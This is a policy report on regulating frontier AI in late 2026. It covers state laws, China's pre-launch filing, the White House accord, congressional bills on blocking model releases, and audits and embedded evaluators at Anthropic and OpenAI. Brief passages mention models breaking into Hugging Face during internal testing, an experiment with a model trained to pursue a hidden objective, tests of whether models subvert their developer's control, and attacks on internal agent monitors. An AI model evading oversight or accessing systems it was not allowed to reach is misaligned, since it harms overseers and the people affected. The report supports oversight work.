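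Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, SB 315, on 6 July 2026. It requires developers to have an independent third party audit their safety practices. No other American jurisdiction requires this, according to the GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* (2026). The paper describes the California, New York and Illinois laws as an apparently deliberate set, in which California's provides transparency, New York's an oversight office and Illinois's the audit.

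*These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*, by the Transparency Coalition, which campaigns for such laws, compares the new auditors to financial accounting firms. Accountants check a company's books against agreed accounting rules, but no comparable rules define an adequate test of an AI model. Like an ISO/IEC 42001 auditor, an AI auditor can confirm that a developer followed its own procedures, but it can say little about whether the tests were good enough unless it also runs the model.

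All three laws let developers meet certain duties by complying with a substantially equivalent federal standard, as Morrison Foerster's *States Build Regulatory Interoperability into Frontier AI Laws* (2026) explains. If Congress or a federal agency adopts such a standard, developers may not have to do the same work twice.

### The first year in California

When Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53, its defenders presented it partly as a way to gather evidence. *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law* (Singer and Phillips-Robins, 2025) called it a blueprint for transparency measures that generate evidence. A duty to describe precautions and report failures should help governments find out which precautions work.

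A year after the law passed, the Carnegie report by Singer, Ziosi and colleagues still supports this reasoning. It argues that acting too early could lock in ineffective rules and that waiting could leave people exposed. It also finds that California needs to strengthen the system of evaluators and assessors around the law and ensure that the government gets enough information about serious incidents. Officials must still decide which companies to cover, how detailed a framework must be and how to sort incident reports by urgency. The report's contributors know the subject well, but some now work for organisations with a stake in it. One has since joined the Office of Emergency Services and another Anthropic, while a member of the advisory group has moved to OpenAI.

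*Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank that generally favours free markets, reaches a similar judgement about the principle. In it, John Bailey considers compulsory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can follow, and values it for holding developers to their safety commitments. Agreement between these two institutions suggests that disclosure has support well beyond the people who want strict regulation, though it does not show whether disclosure is enough.

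California's government evidently thinks it is not. On 18 November 2026, eight days after the Carnegie report appeared, Newsom proposed baseline safety standards for developers and compulsory third-party oversight. *Newsom pitches California AI rules as US template* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) reports that he also wants emergency powers to shut down AI systems and a cap on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. The standards and oversight would fill the gaps described above, since SB 53 sets no minimum quality for a test and gives nobody outside the company a routine right to repeat it.

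Researchers cannot easily tell from the first year of evidence how much of what companies now do is due to SB 53, because developers had published safety frameworks before the law required them and several had invited outside testers. Better evidence of the law's effect would be a company changing a launch because its published framework required it to, or the prosecution of a company that ignored its framework.

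### China's check before a service opens

China's Interim Measures for generative AI, in force since August 2023, apply to services offered to the public. If a service has "public opinion properties" or the "capacity for social mobilization", the provider must carry out a security assessment and file the service's algorithm with the authorities. These phrases are broad enough to cover practically any popular chatbot. Public-facing services enter registries run by the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator (Carvao, 2026, *Pre-Deployment AI Evaluation Moves From China’s Model To Washington*).

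The provider first assesses its own model against the national standard described earlier. It then sends the results to the regulator's provincial office, with supporting material such as its test questions and list of blocked keywords. Officials there can test the model with questions themselves. If they are satisfied, they pass the file to the national regulator, which makes the final decision. Approved services get a filing number. A business that builds its product on an already approved model normally goes through a simpler local registration.

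In China, a provider that needs a filing number cannot lawfully open its service to the public without one, so "filing" works much like a licence. Chinese officials can examine the evidence and refuse before the public has access, a power their European and American counterparts lack. They apply it mainly to content. The EU's rules instead focus on tests for weapons, cyberattack and loss-of-control risks, but require no official decision before launch.

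Under these measures, a company has to file only if it offers a service to the public in China, not if it only uses a model for its own research. The model's size and abilities do not affect whether the company must file, so a modest chatbot with a large audience may face more scrutiny than a far more capable model that stays inside a laboratory.

Carvao sees a parallel between China's procedure and early testing in the United States, since both governments want to see powerful models before release. He warns that a safety review without clear limits can turn into a licensing system. China's example partly supports this warning, because officials who can hold up a service can also check it for things other than safety. The table compares China's procedure with the European and American laws.

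| | European Union | California, New York and Illinois | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | General-purpose models with systemic risk, presumed above 10^25 operations | In California and New York, models above 10^26 operations, with the main duties for developers with revenue above $500 million | Public generative AI services that could influence opinion or mobilise people |
| Testing | Developer must evaluate the model, with no pass mark in the law | No prescribed test; large developers in California must follow their own published framework | Provider must assess the service, mainly for banned content |
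| Disclosure | Reports and incidents go to the AI Office; the public gets a summary of training content | Published safety frameworks; incident reports to the state | Assessment and supporting documents go to the regulator |
| Outside checks | Commission can evaluate a model; the voluntary code calls for independent evaluators, with exceptions | Independent audit of safety practices in Illinois only; oversight office in New York | Regulator reviews the filing before the service opens |
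| Sanctions | Fines up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher; restriction, withdrawal or recall | Up to $1 million per violation in California; up to $1 million, then $3 million, in New York | No public launch without a filing; regulator can order a service to stop |

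## Should a government be able to block a release?

No American law in force requires developers to get government approval before releasing a frontier model. During 2026 the federal government was able to examine new models more closely, always with the developers' consent. By December, members of Congress had written three bills that would let the government block a release.

### What Washington arranged in 2026

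In May the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department body that tests frontier models, made testing agreements with developers. President Trump's order of 2 June added the voluntary hacking tests described earlier. According to Stanciuc, officials finished the testing framework by the order's deadline and were then discussing next steps.

On 29 September SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic signed an accord with the White House. It contained four commitments but no dates. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reported that the dates came on 3 December, after the companies met the administration's AI task force. By 31 December each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor, and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum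 internal standards for those controls.

The controls are meant to ensure that models "do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways", according to the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. This aim is a direct response to the summer's break-ins. The last commitment is weaker, because each company promises only that it "will aim" to have an independent committee of its board review compliance by the end of January.

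A company can meet the December deadline for an auditor by signing a contract. The accord doesn't set a deadline for the auditor to finish, and Stan notes that the pledges remain voluntary. The companies set their own minimum standards. Microsoft and Amazon have not signed the accord, and a new developer would have no obligations under it.

### Does a release already need approval in practice?

Some reporting suggests that the US government can already block a release in practice. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) write in *The strongest AI bills yet* that a bill requiring federal approval before release would in effect formalise the Trump administration's current approach. They give no example of a release that officials refused or a company that waited for permission.

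The June order is voluntary and gives officials no power to refuse a launch. The accord concerns how companies monitor their models, and the commitments the White House has published include nothing about permission to launch.

The administration can influence developers without a statute. It cut off British testers' early access to American models, and later restored it, by asking the companies. A company that wants government contracts, or fears an investigation, may well treat a quiet objection to a launch as an order. It is therefore plausible that developers now seek informal approval before a launch, but showing this would take a documented case of a delayed or cancelled launch.

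Informal approval, if it exists, is probably the worst form of the power to block a release. Outsiders cannot see what standard officials apply. A company has no written decision to challenge, and the public cannot tell whether a model was released because it was safe or because officials favoured its developer.

### Who has to prove what

A government can block a release through a licence or an emergency power. Under a licence, the developer may not release the model until an official is satisfied. Under an emergency power, the developer may release it unless an official finds that it is too dangerous. The two lead to different decisions only when the evidence about a model's danger is unclear, as it usually is for frontier models.

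OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra is a good test case because the company could not rule out that the model had reached the Critical level for hacking. That doubt would have been enough to keep it off the market under a licensing law until somebody resolved it, whereas an official using an emergency power would have had to show that the danger was real, with evidence held mostly by the company.

Licensing fails badly when the tests are poor or officials are slow, because it delays harmless models, while an emergency power doesn't work if officials learn too little or learn it too late. The choice between them depends largely on how bad the worst case is and on whether the developer can undo a mistake, which it cannot do with open weights.

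### Three bills in Congress

Senators had already proposed federal approval of advanced AI systems before this year's accidents. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a Senate bill from September 2025, would have kept these systems off the market until they met safety criteria in a programme run by the Department of Energy (Nextgov, *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market*, 2025). The bills now under discussion would give the job to the Commerce Department instead.

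The FRONTIER Act grew out of a 269-page discussion draft that Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released in June. The draft's most disputed provision, described in Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), would have blocked state laws about AI development for three years. The draft would also have written CAISI into statute, according to the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *GAAIA Discussion Draft Section by Section*, and put it in charge of a scheme of outside audits, which LawAI summarises. Six members, three from each party, introduced the narrower FRONTIER Act on 23 July. The House sent it to two committees, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists no action since. Trahan has since revised it, but Obernolte has so far not put his name to the new version.

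The other two are newer. Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer published an outline of the SAFE AI Act on 19 November and a discussion draft soon afterwards. Maloy is a Republican, so the SAFE AI Act is the only one of the three current texts with support from both parties. Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December, according to Targeted News Service.

| | SAFE AI | MONITOR | FRONTIER |
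|---|---|---|---|
| Who tests or assesses | Government evaluators placed inside companies | Independent verification organisations | Independent verification organisations licensed by the Commerce Department |
| What the developer must satisfy | Safety standards set by the government | A federal licensing regime | Its own safety framework, which must meet federal minimum requirements |
| How a release is stopped | Commerce Secretary can block it | No release without approval | Commerce Secretary can issue an emergency order |

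Hashim and colleagues consider SAFE AI the strongest of the three. Its evaluators would test a model both before the company used it internally and before release. CAISI could limit how fast a company's models gain abilities and require a stated level of human oversight, which would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research. The bill would also make developers liable when their models do unintended things to third parties. None of the three would override stronger state laws, and *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026) calls SAFE AI "a floor – not a ceiling".

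The weakness of SAFE AI is its timetable. The Commerce Secretary would get the emergency power to halt a model almost at once, but most of the other provisions would start only after 18 months. The government would therefore have this power long before it had inspectors who could advise when to use it. At the rate METR measured, models' time horizons would grow 32-fold in those 18 months.

### How FRONTIER would work

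The July text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations and sorts their developers by size. A "large" developer has had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI over the past three years. It must publish a safety framework, follow it, and hire an auditor every year to check that it did. A "very large" developer has had more than $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion over the same period. It must also retain a licensed assessor to judge the quality of the framework.

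The assessor reports at least every six months. It has to decide whether the company has reduced catastrophic risk far enough that the model's expected benefits outweigh what remains, taking account of how likely and how large each is. In symbols, the model passes if

B > p × H

where B is the expected benefit, p the chance of a catastrophe and H the harm it would do. Suppose a model would bring $2 billion in benefits over a year and carries a 1% chance of an incident costing $100 billion. The expected harm is $1 billion and the model passes. If the chance is 3%, the expected harm is $3 billion and it fails. The rule is a reasonable one, but no test now available can tell a 1% chance of a catastrophe from a 3% chance, so two honest assessors could reach opposite answers about the same model.

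If the assessor finds a weakness, the company has 14 days to describe what it will do. The assessor then has seven days to say whether that is enough, and the Commerce Department receives the whole exchange. The bill would fine a company up to $1 million a day for refusing the assessor access or misreporting its response, but not for declining to follow the assessor's advice. Later regulations could make some corrections compulsory. Until then, a company could keep selling a model that its assessor considered inadequately protected.

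The assessor's only other option is the emergency power. If it finds an "imminent catastrophic risk", it must refer the matter to the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours. The Secretary can then suspend or restrict the model's development, release or internal use. The threshold for a catastrophe is the same as in California's law.

The bill defines "imminent" as a present or impending *risk*, so an attack need not be under way. On that wording, a model with weak safeguards that could help make a biological weapon presents an imminent risk as soon as the public can use it, even if no one is planning an attack. A judge might read the word more strictly.

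The order can bar some customers and allow others, or lift the restriction for anyone who applies particular safeguards, so the Secretary could keep a hacking model from the public while security firms used it to repair software. It takes effect when officials serve it on the company, and by default it covers retrained versions of the model, so a developer could not avoid it by slightly adjusting the weights. The Secretary must give written reasons, state what would end the order, and consult the department's under secretary for AI security, but can overrule that official. This makes decisions quick and leaves them to a political appointee.

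A developer does not have to publish its report on a new model until it releases the model. The government might therefore first hear of a dangerous open-weight model on the day people start downloading it, when an emergency order could no longer do much. The licensed assessors might give earlier warning, but they could start late. A company has a year to hire one after the department first licenses an assessor with room for the work. If officials need the full 180 days the bill allows for writing the licensing rules, assessments might not begin for 18 months, and they would not begin at all if no qualified assessor came forward.

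### Narrower powers, and a private regulator

Some developers accept that a government should be able to block a model but want to limit when it can. According to Politico's account, relayed in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), Anthropic showed members of Congress a draft bill that would allow a block only where a model poses a foreseeable, imminent risk of harm on the same scale as in FRONTIER. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's control. Independent evaluators registered with the Commerce Department would periodically examine companies and their models. The draft would also override some state laws.

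Anthropic calls these policies sensible and says it has argued for them since June. Hashim (2026) replies in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that the draft is much weaker than FRONTIER and arguably makes it legally harder than it is today to stop a dangerous model. That could happen if the draft's list of permitted grounds for blocking a model prevented officials from using other legal grounds. The list also omits chemical and nuclear weapons, which FRONTIER includes.

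Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has separately proposed certification like that used in aviation. The company's draft would instead let a model go on sale unless the government could show imminent danger.

Aviation also shows how certification can weaken. The US Federal Aviation Administration lets manufacturers' employees do much of the checking on its behalf because they know the aircraft best, and it did so with Boeing's 737 MAX. Two of those aircraft crashed within five months in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, after pilots struggled with a flight-control system whose dangers the certification process had missed. A certificate provides little assurance if the certifier depends on the applicant to explain what needs checking, and AI developers have a larger knowledge advantage over their regulators than aircraft makers do.

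Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, favours an industry-funded body like FINRA, the private organisation that regulates American stockbrokers. FINRA examines the firms whose fees fund it, and can fine them or expel them from the business. The Securities and Exchange Commission, a federal agency, supervises FINRA and approves its rules. A similar body for AI could pay enough to hire good testers and rewrite its tests without waiting for Congress.

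But FINRA has more than 3,000 member firms, so it can discipline any one of them without endangering its budget. A body for frontier AI might have half a dozen members, each paying a large share of its budget, so it would need a fee that companies could not withhold and a government agency able to overrule it. The law also requires brokers to belong to a supervised body. Without a similar requirement, an AI developer that disliked a test result could leave.

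In the US Senate, John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar have been negotiating another version. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, cites a September Reuters report that the bill would require companies to design their products to prevent catastrophes and let the government block models it judged unsafe. A company could challenge the decision in federal court. The negotiators had published no text and disagreed about who should run the tests. Klobuchar wanted developers to work with government experts, while the Massachusetts Senate has provided for independent evaluators.

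### Have voluntary promises worked?

The argument for compulsion would be weak if companies reliably did what they promised. In 2025 Jennifer Wang and colleagues tried to measure how well 16 companies had kept the voluntary commitments they made to the White House, beginning in 2023. They scored each company against the eight commitments, based on what it had publicly disclosed. The average score was 53%, and the highest was OpenAI's, at 83%. On protecting model weights from theft, the average was 17%, and 11 of the 16 companies scored zero.

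These scores measure disclosure, so a company that guards its weights well but doesn't say so gets no credit. Some of the zeros may reflect caution about describing security measures in public. The study is stronger evidence that voluntary commitments leave outsiders uninformed than that companies broke them. It is also more than a year old, and practice has changed considerably since.

Voluntary testing has improved. Most of the developers that promised at Bletchley to give pre-release access were slow to do so, but by late 2026 OpenAI was letting AISI test an unreleased model with its safeguards against hacking turned off. Voluntary testing has also produced some of the best evidence about frontier models, but it covers only the companies that choose to take part, and they can stop.

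In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, Schiff (2026) welcomes the proposal to put independent monitors inside AI companies. His main argument for a law is that only legislation can make every company accept them. In September a coalition of campaign groups went further in a letter to Senate leaders, published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026). The coalition asked for binding safety standards written by the government and compulsory independent audits, arguing that transparency alone will keep falling short. Its letter relies on the summer's accidents and whistleblowers' accounts, and does not measure how well companies have kept their commitments.

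Patchy disclosure and refusals to be tested are reasons to compel disclosure and testing, but none of this evidence directly supports a power to block releases. The argument for that power has to be that the company deciding whether to launch collects the revenue while strangers bear much of the harm. OpenAI rated GPT-6.2 Astra as Critical for hacking and released it with tighter safeguards. That may have been the right decision, but if the safeguards had been inadequate, no American official had clear authority to rule them inadequate and enforce that ruling.

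### What compulsory testing would cost

Running a test is cheap compared with making a model. AISI's 12 attempts on the Zero Energy network with GPT-6.2 Astra cost about $2,000 in total at the median price, while developing a leading model costs hundreds of millions. People and preparation are the expensive parts of testing, and AISI spent five months building that network. Still, a developer large enough for FRONTIER's top tier has spent an average of at least $3.3 billion a year on AI. Spending $10 million a year on assessment, enough to pay for a sizeable team, would be 0.3% of that.

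Delay could do more harm. The June order allows 30 days for a federal review, and at the current pace time horizons grow by about a fifth in a month, so a developer delayed that long would be at a noticeable disadvantage if its rivals were not. Users would also lose a month of the model's benefits. If the model finds software flaws, defenders could lose a month they would have had to repair them.

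Much of this delay is avoidable, because testers can start while the developer is still finishing the model and repeat only the most important tests on the final version. Officials could also let vetted users have the model first. It is harder to decide what should happen when testers run out of time. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), from the Institute for Security and Technology, examines a proposed federal framework in which CAISI would have to evaluate every frontier model before release but could not block any release. If CAISI missed a deadline, the developer could launch. The institute points out that such a rule would bind developers only to the extent that CAISI had enough staff to keep up.

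Without a deadline for reviews, an understaffed agency could halt the industry by doing nothing. A sensible compromise would begin the review period only when the developer has provided full access, and let officials extend it once, with written reasons, if a test has shown a dangerous ability and nobody has yet tested the safeguards. A company that withheld information would then delay its own release, and an agency could not put off a decision indefinitely.

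### Would it entrench the largest companies?

The fixed costs of compliance are a heavier burden for a start-up than for a large developer, which can spread them over billions in sales. Critics of licensing suspect that some large developers support it for that reason.

FRONTIER answers the objection by requiring a licensed assessor only for companies that pass both the revenue and the spending threshold. This protects challengers, but a start-up could raise and spend $20 billion, sell very little, and never need an assessor, however capable its model was. The under secretary can raise the thresholds, including the one for computation, but the bill provides no way to lower them. As training becomes more efficient, more dangerous models will fall below the computation threshold.

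It would be better to choose tests based on what a model can do and to use public money to test small developers' models. A start-up's model that can break into a hardened network on its own is about as dangerous as a large company's, and testing it would cost the government less than leaving it unexamined.

### Can officials be trusted to judge?

A regulator that knows less than the companies may defer to them, and one that employs their former staff may come to share their views. Private assessors face a similar risk of bias when developers pay them. Both FRONTIER and Anthropic's draft allow developers to do so, and guard against bias by setting conditions on how the assessors are paid.

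Washington pays less attention to the opposite danger, that an official who can stop a model on safety grounds can also threaten to stop it because its answers embarrass the government or its developer has fallen out with the president. China's filing system shows how easily one power can serve both safety and political purposes. The best protections are a narrow list of dangers that justify an order, written findings, an expiry date and quick access to a court. FRONTIER has written findings and provides for orders to lapse, and its list of dangers excludes offensive or politically unwelcome content. Its weakness is that one member of the president's cabinet makes the final decision.

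AISI's work on Zero Energy shows that a government can build the necessary expertise, though the European AI Office's safety team is small. The Institute for Security and Technology argues that with only about five frontier developers to cover, government assessors could be set up faster than a new private industry and be more independent. That seems right for the tests that a decision to block a release would depend on. A government that has to rely on a private report to justify an emergency order will struggle to defend the order in court if the developer hires better experts.

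### Models that never leave the company

A developer can avoid a rule that applies only at release by not releasing the model. It could use its best model internally to write software, run research and build the next model, while selling the public a weaker one. It would lose some revenue, but it might accept that if the model sped up its research enough.

Blocking a release would keep the danger inside the company, where it is harder to see. The models that broke into Hugging Face in July were in internal testing, so requiring approval before release would not have prevented the break-in. Strict release rules could even make matters worse by keeping capable models for longer inside a few companies, where outsiders learn of accidents only if the company reports them.

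The objection is to rules that begin at release, but legislators can write rules that begin earlier. FRONTIER's emergency orders can cover development and internal use, and large developers would have to send the Commerce Department a summary of the risks from internal use every three months by default. Those summaries would describe only what the company had noticed and chosen to include. SAFE AI would go further by having on-site government evaluators test a model before staff use it. It is the only arrangement now before Congress under which an official could expect to know about a dangerous model early enough to stop its first use.

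## How can an outsider check what a developer says?

Outsiders have to trust a developer on nearly everything it says about its models. Even a government evaluator working inside the company would have to trust it on some points, such as whether the model the evaluator sees is the one the engineers are using. Suppose a developer announces that it tested a new model for hacking ability before release and that the model failed every task. That announcement contains four claims, and each needs its own evidence.

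| Claim | Evidence that would settle it |
|---|---|
| The developer ran the test it describes | Time-stamped logs of every run, including tests it left out of its report |
| It ran the test on this model | A fingerprint of the weights, with a record of the tools, budget and safeguards |
| The model got this result | Full transcripts and scores, or a repeat of the test by someone else |
| The released model is the one the developer tested | A matching fingerprint, or a proof, from the servers that answer the public |

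Logs of unreported tests matter because a developer can mislead people using only true results. Suppose a dangerous model has a 30% chance of looking harmless on any one version of a test. A developer that tries five versions has an 83% chance of getting at least one harmless-looking result, and could publish only that result.

Vaguer announcements are harder to check. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, worries that talk of verifying and auditing is premature, because companies rarely make structured claims about risk that anyone could clearly confirm or refute. (Ajeya Cotra works at METR but wrote in a personal capacity.) She seems right about a claim such as "the risk is low", which depends on judgment and an immature science. But the four claims in the table are matters of record, and an outsider with enough access could confirm or refute them today.

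### What each kind of access can settle

Someone who has only the published report can check whether the numbers add up and compare them with other developers' numbers, but cannot see what the developer omitted. Anyone who can send prompts to the released model can also rerun some of the developer's tests. If a developer reports that its model refuses 95% of a published set of dangerous requests, and an outsider finds that it refuses 60%, the developer needs to explain the difference. This black-box access is much less useful for measuring ability, because refusals can hide what the model is able to do. The outsider also can't tell which model is answering.

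Testing a version without safeguards, as AISI did in its Zero Energy test, avoids the problem of refusals. OpenAI has let outside groups test early versions of its models since GPT-4. These testers can measure a model's ability properly, but they still rely on the developer to tell them how the test version differs from the product.

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) makes the best-known case for giving auditors more than the ability to send prompts. An auditor limited to prompts has to guess which ones will produce harmful answers, and may never find a rare trigger. With white-box access, which opens the model's inner workings to inspection, the auditor can calculate how each small change to a prompt would alter the chance of a harmful answer, and use the results to search for the prompts most likely to produce one. The auditor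 can also use probes and extra training to look for hidden abilities. The paper also calls for access to training data, code and internal test results. To address the fear of theft, it argues that auditors can use these methods through a controlled interface or at the company's offices, without holding a copy of the weights.

In 2025, Anthropic tested a version of this argument by training a model to pursue a hidden objective and asking four teams to identify it. The three teams with the weights and the training data succeeded, while the team that could only query the model failed. The experiment was small and can't show whether the weights or the data helped more, but it supports the view that testers can miss something important if they only prompt the model.

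Even a model's weights reveal little about how the company uses it. Much of the danger depends on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every copy of the model, as Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out. Outsiders need to read documents and talk to staff to check those procedures. METR used existing internal papers, written answers to its questions and interviews with key employees to review Anthropic's 2025 report on the risk of sabotage by its models. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* assessed each company as a whole instead of a single model, so that METR could repeat the assessment regularly without waiting for a launch.

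Anthropic's August 2026 risk report shows that internal documents can give outsiders information they could not get by questioning the model. The public version stated that AI was making the company's research much faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version gave a central estimate just below two but conceded that the true figure might plausibly be higher. METR, which had read both versions, calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

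Access to staff and systems also lets outsiders test a company's defences. In early 2026 a METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its internal AI agents, and found several new vulnerabilities. METR's *Updates* lists a similar three-week exercise at OpenAI in October, in which a METR employee and one from Redwood Research, another safety organisation, found a number of vulnerabilities. Both companies already had specialists working on these systems, so even a few weeks of outside testing seems to be very useful.

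"Audited" can mean many things, so readers need to know how deep an audit went. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage et al., 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels, ranging from a time-limited audit of one system to continuous checks meant to work even if the company tries to deceive the auditor. The six developers that, as Stan reported, promised the White House an external auditor by 31 December could keep their promise with an audit at either end of that scale.

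### The assessors inside Anthropic and OpenAI

After the Hugging Face break-in became public, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed his company to giving outside evaluators ongoing, employee-like access. OpenAI's Sam Altman made a similar promise in September. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a METR team had started work. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, names METR, Apollo Research, Transluce (a non-profit laboratory that studies how models behave) and Goodfire (a company that studies their inner workings).

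| Arrangement | What the outsiders examine | Main terms |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risks, incidents and safety practices across the company | Six staff; Anthropic cannot block a report but can require redactions in set categories |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models try to subvert their developer's control, and whether anyone would notice | Six staff for four months; two public reports, with redactions of confidential information |
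| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of training by reward, with a test of its monitoring to follow | METR sets its own priorities within the agreed access |
| Transluce at OpenAI | The quality of OpenAI's own tests for deception, manipulation and cheating | Six weeks from early December; nothing public about models that OpenAI uses only internally |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | What happens inside models during training | Findings go mainly to OpenAI's researchers, with some publication |

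Anthropic's terms are the most generous. *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026) reports that METR's staff have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk team. Anthropic encourages its employees to talk to them as they would to colleagues. The company can insist on redactions only in categories fixed in advance, such as customer data, legal advice and details of how it designs its models. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified. METR (2026) had already done this in March, when it reviewed five redactions in Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.6 and found that each disclosure would have harmed the company in some way while adding little to what the public knew about the risk.

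OpenAI's arrangements are narrower than Altman's promise. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that its access is not comparable to an employee's. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four assessors seemed free to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. If an OpenAI employee who is not on an approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantial conversation. OpenAI replied that no standards for such assessments exist yet, that it expects to deepen the assessments, and that assessors can ask to speak to people who are not on the list.

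Apollo also cannot publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it some other way. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes these terms in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. The rule is reasonable because an engineer's offhand remark may be wrong, but it gives the company some control over which facts reach the public. As a safeguard, Apollo can report that OpenAI declined to confirm something and explain how this limited its conclusions. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) treats the right to explain such limits as essential to the agreement. Transluce has a similar right and will publish which requests for more access OpenAI granted and which it refused, so that outsiders can treat a refusal as evidence.

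The ban on publishing results about internal-only models is more serious, because some of the worst known incidents happened before a model's release. Transluce will have access to at least one internal-only model. Its complete findings will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so somebody other than management will see them, but the public will have to rely on the committee to act on anything alarming.

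The assessors' resources are modest too. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) estimates that METR's autumn assessment of AI research at Anthropic took the equivalent of two and a half full-time people over eleven weeks, or roughly half a year of one person's work, and included about fifteen interviews. Six people from Apollo working full-time for four months would amount to two years of one person's work, on a narrower question.

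Deep access also creates a security risk, because an evaluator that knows several companies' secrets is an attractive target. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers stole one of its access keys for public models in March, and that they probed its systems in May and tried but failed to reach internal data. It believes they obtained nothing sensitive. METR (2026) also reports that it sorts information into six levels of confidentiality, and that only the researchers directly involved know about unreleased models, which they discuss under code names. These precautions seem sensible, but a developer still has to consider the security of every evaluator it lets in.

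### Who chooses and pays the auditor

When the public relies on an outsider's report, it has to trust the outsider instead of the company. Readers of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) have to trust METR to an unusual degree, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR's independence therefore matters a great deal.

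Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not one. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a shared research centre that also hosts some of them. An accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would generally be considered to have a conflict of interest, and Gyges thinks many at METR would fail a similar test. Gyges also objects that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic could revoke any authority METR has.

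METR has a stronger answer to the concern about money. According to METR, it is funded by donations, takes no funding from AI companies and refuses gifts from employees of frontier developers, though it uses large amounts of free computing from the companies. It raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026, so it has little need for developers' fees. Transluce is also taking no payment for its pilot, although OpenAI is covering the computing costs. METR's public criticism of Anthropic's August report is some evidence that friendships haven't stopped it from speaking out. The concern about authority is harder to answer. No law obliges Anthropic to keep giving METR access, and an evaluator that fears losing access has a reason to soften its next report.

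Goodfire's position is more awkward. Mowshowitz relays a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying the company for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. He thinks Goodfire's arrangement with OpenAI looks a lot like contract work. The work may still be very useful, but the public should probably think of it as help for the developer rather than as an audit.

Financial auditors have faced such conflicts too. In 2000 Arthur Andersen earned about $25 million for auditing the energy company Enron and about $27 million for other work, such as consulting. Enron collapsed the following year, after Andersen had approved misleading accounts. Congress responded in 2002 by barring auditors of listed companies from selling most other services to the companies they audit. It also required a committee of independent directors to hire the auditor and created a public body to inspect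 audit firms. These reforms reduced the conflict but did not end it, because companies still pay their auditors.

Most of this could be applied to AI, but very strict rules on independence would weaken the testing. Few people can test a frontier model well, and many of them have worked at a developer or have friends at one. Excluding them all would leave the work to less skilled people, who would miss problems. It would be better to bar evaluators from owning shares in a developer or selling it other services, require a waiting period before they take a job there, and make them disclose personal ties. OpenAI's protocols already provide for disclosures and waiting periods.

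There is better evidence for changing who picks the auditor. Factories in the Indian state of Gujarat normally chose and paid the firms that measured their pollution. In a two-year experiment published in 2013, Duflo and colleagues assigned auditors at random to some of the factories, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had other people repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution standard, and the factories then cut their emissions. Because the researchers made several changes at once, it is unclear how much of the effect came from random assignment.

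A government could do something similar by charging developers a fee and choosing the evaluator by lot. The choice would not be very random, because there are only a handful of competent evaluators and some specialise in one kind of test, but it would still prevent a developer from picking the friendliest one. Repeat measurements may be the more valuable part. A second evaluator could rerun a few important tests, and the first would know this in advance.

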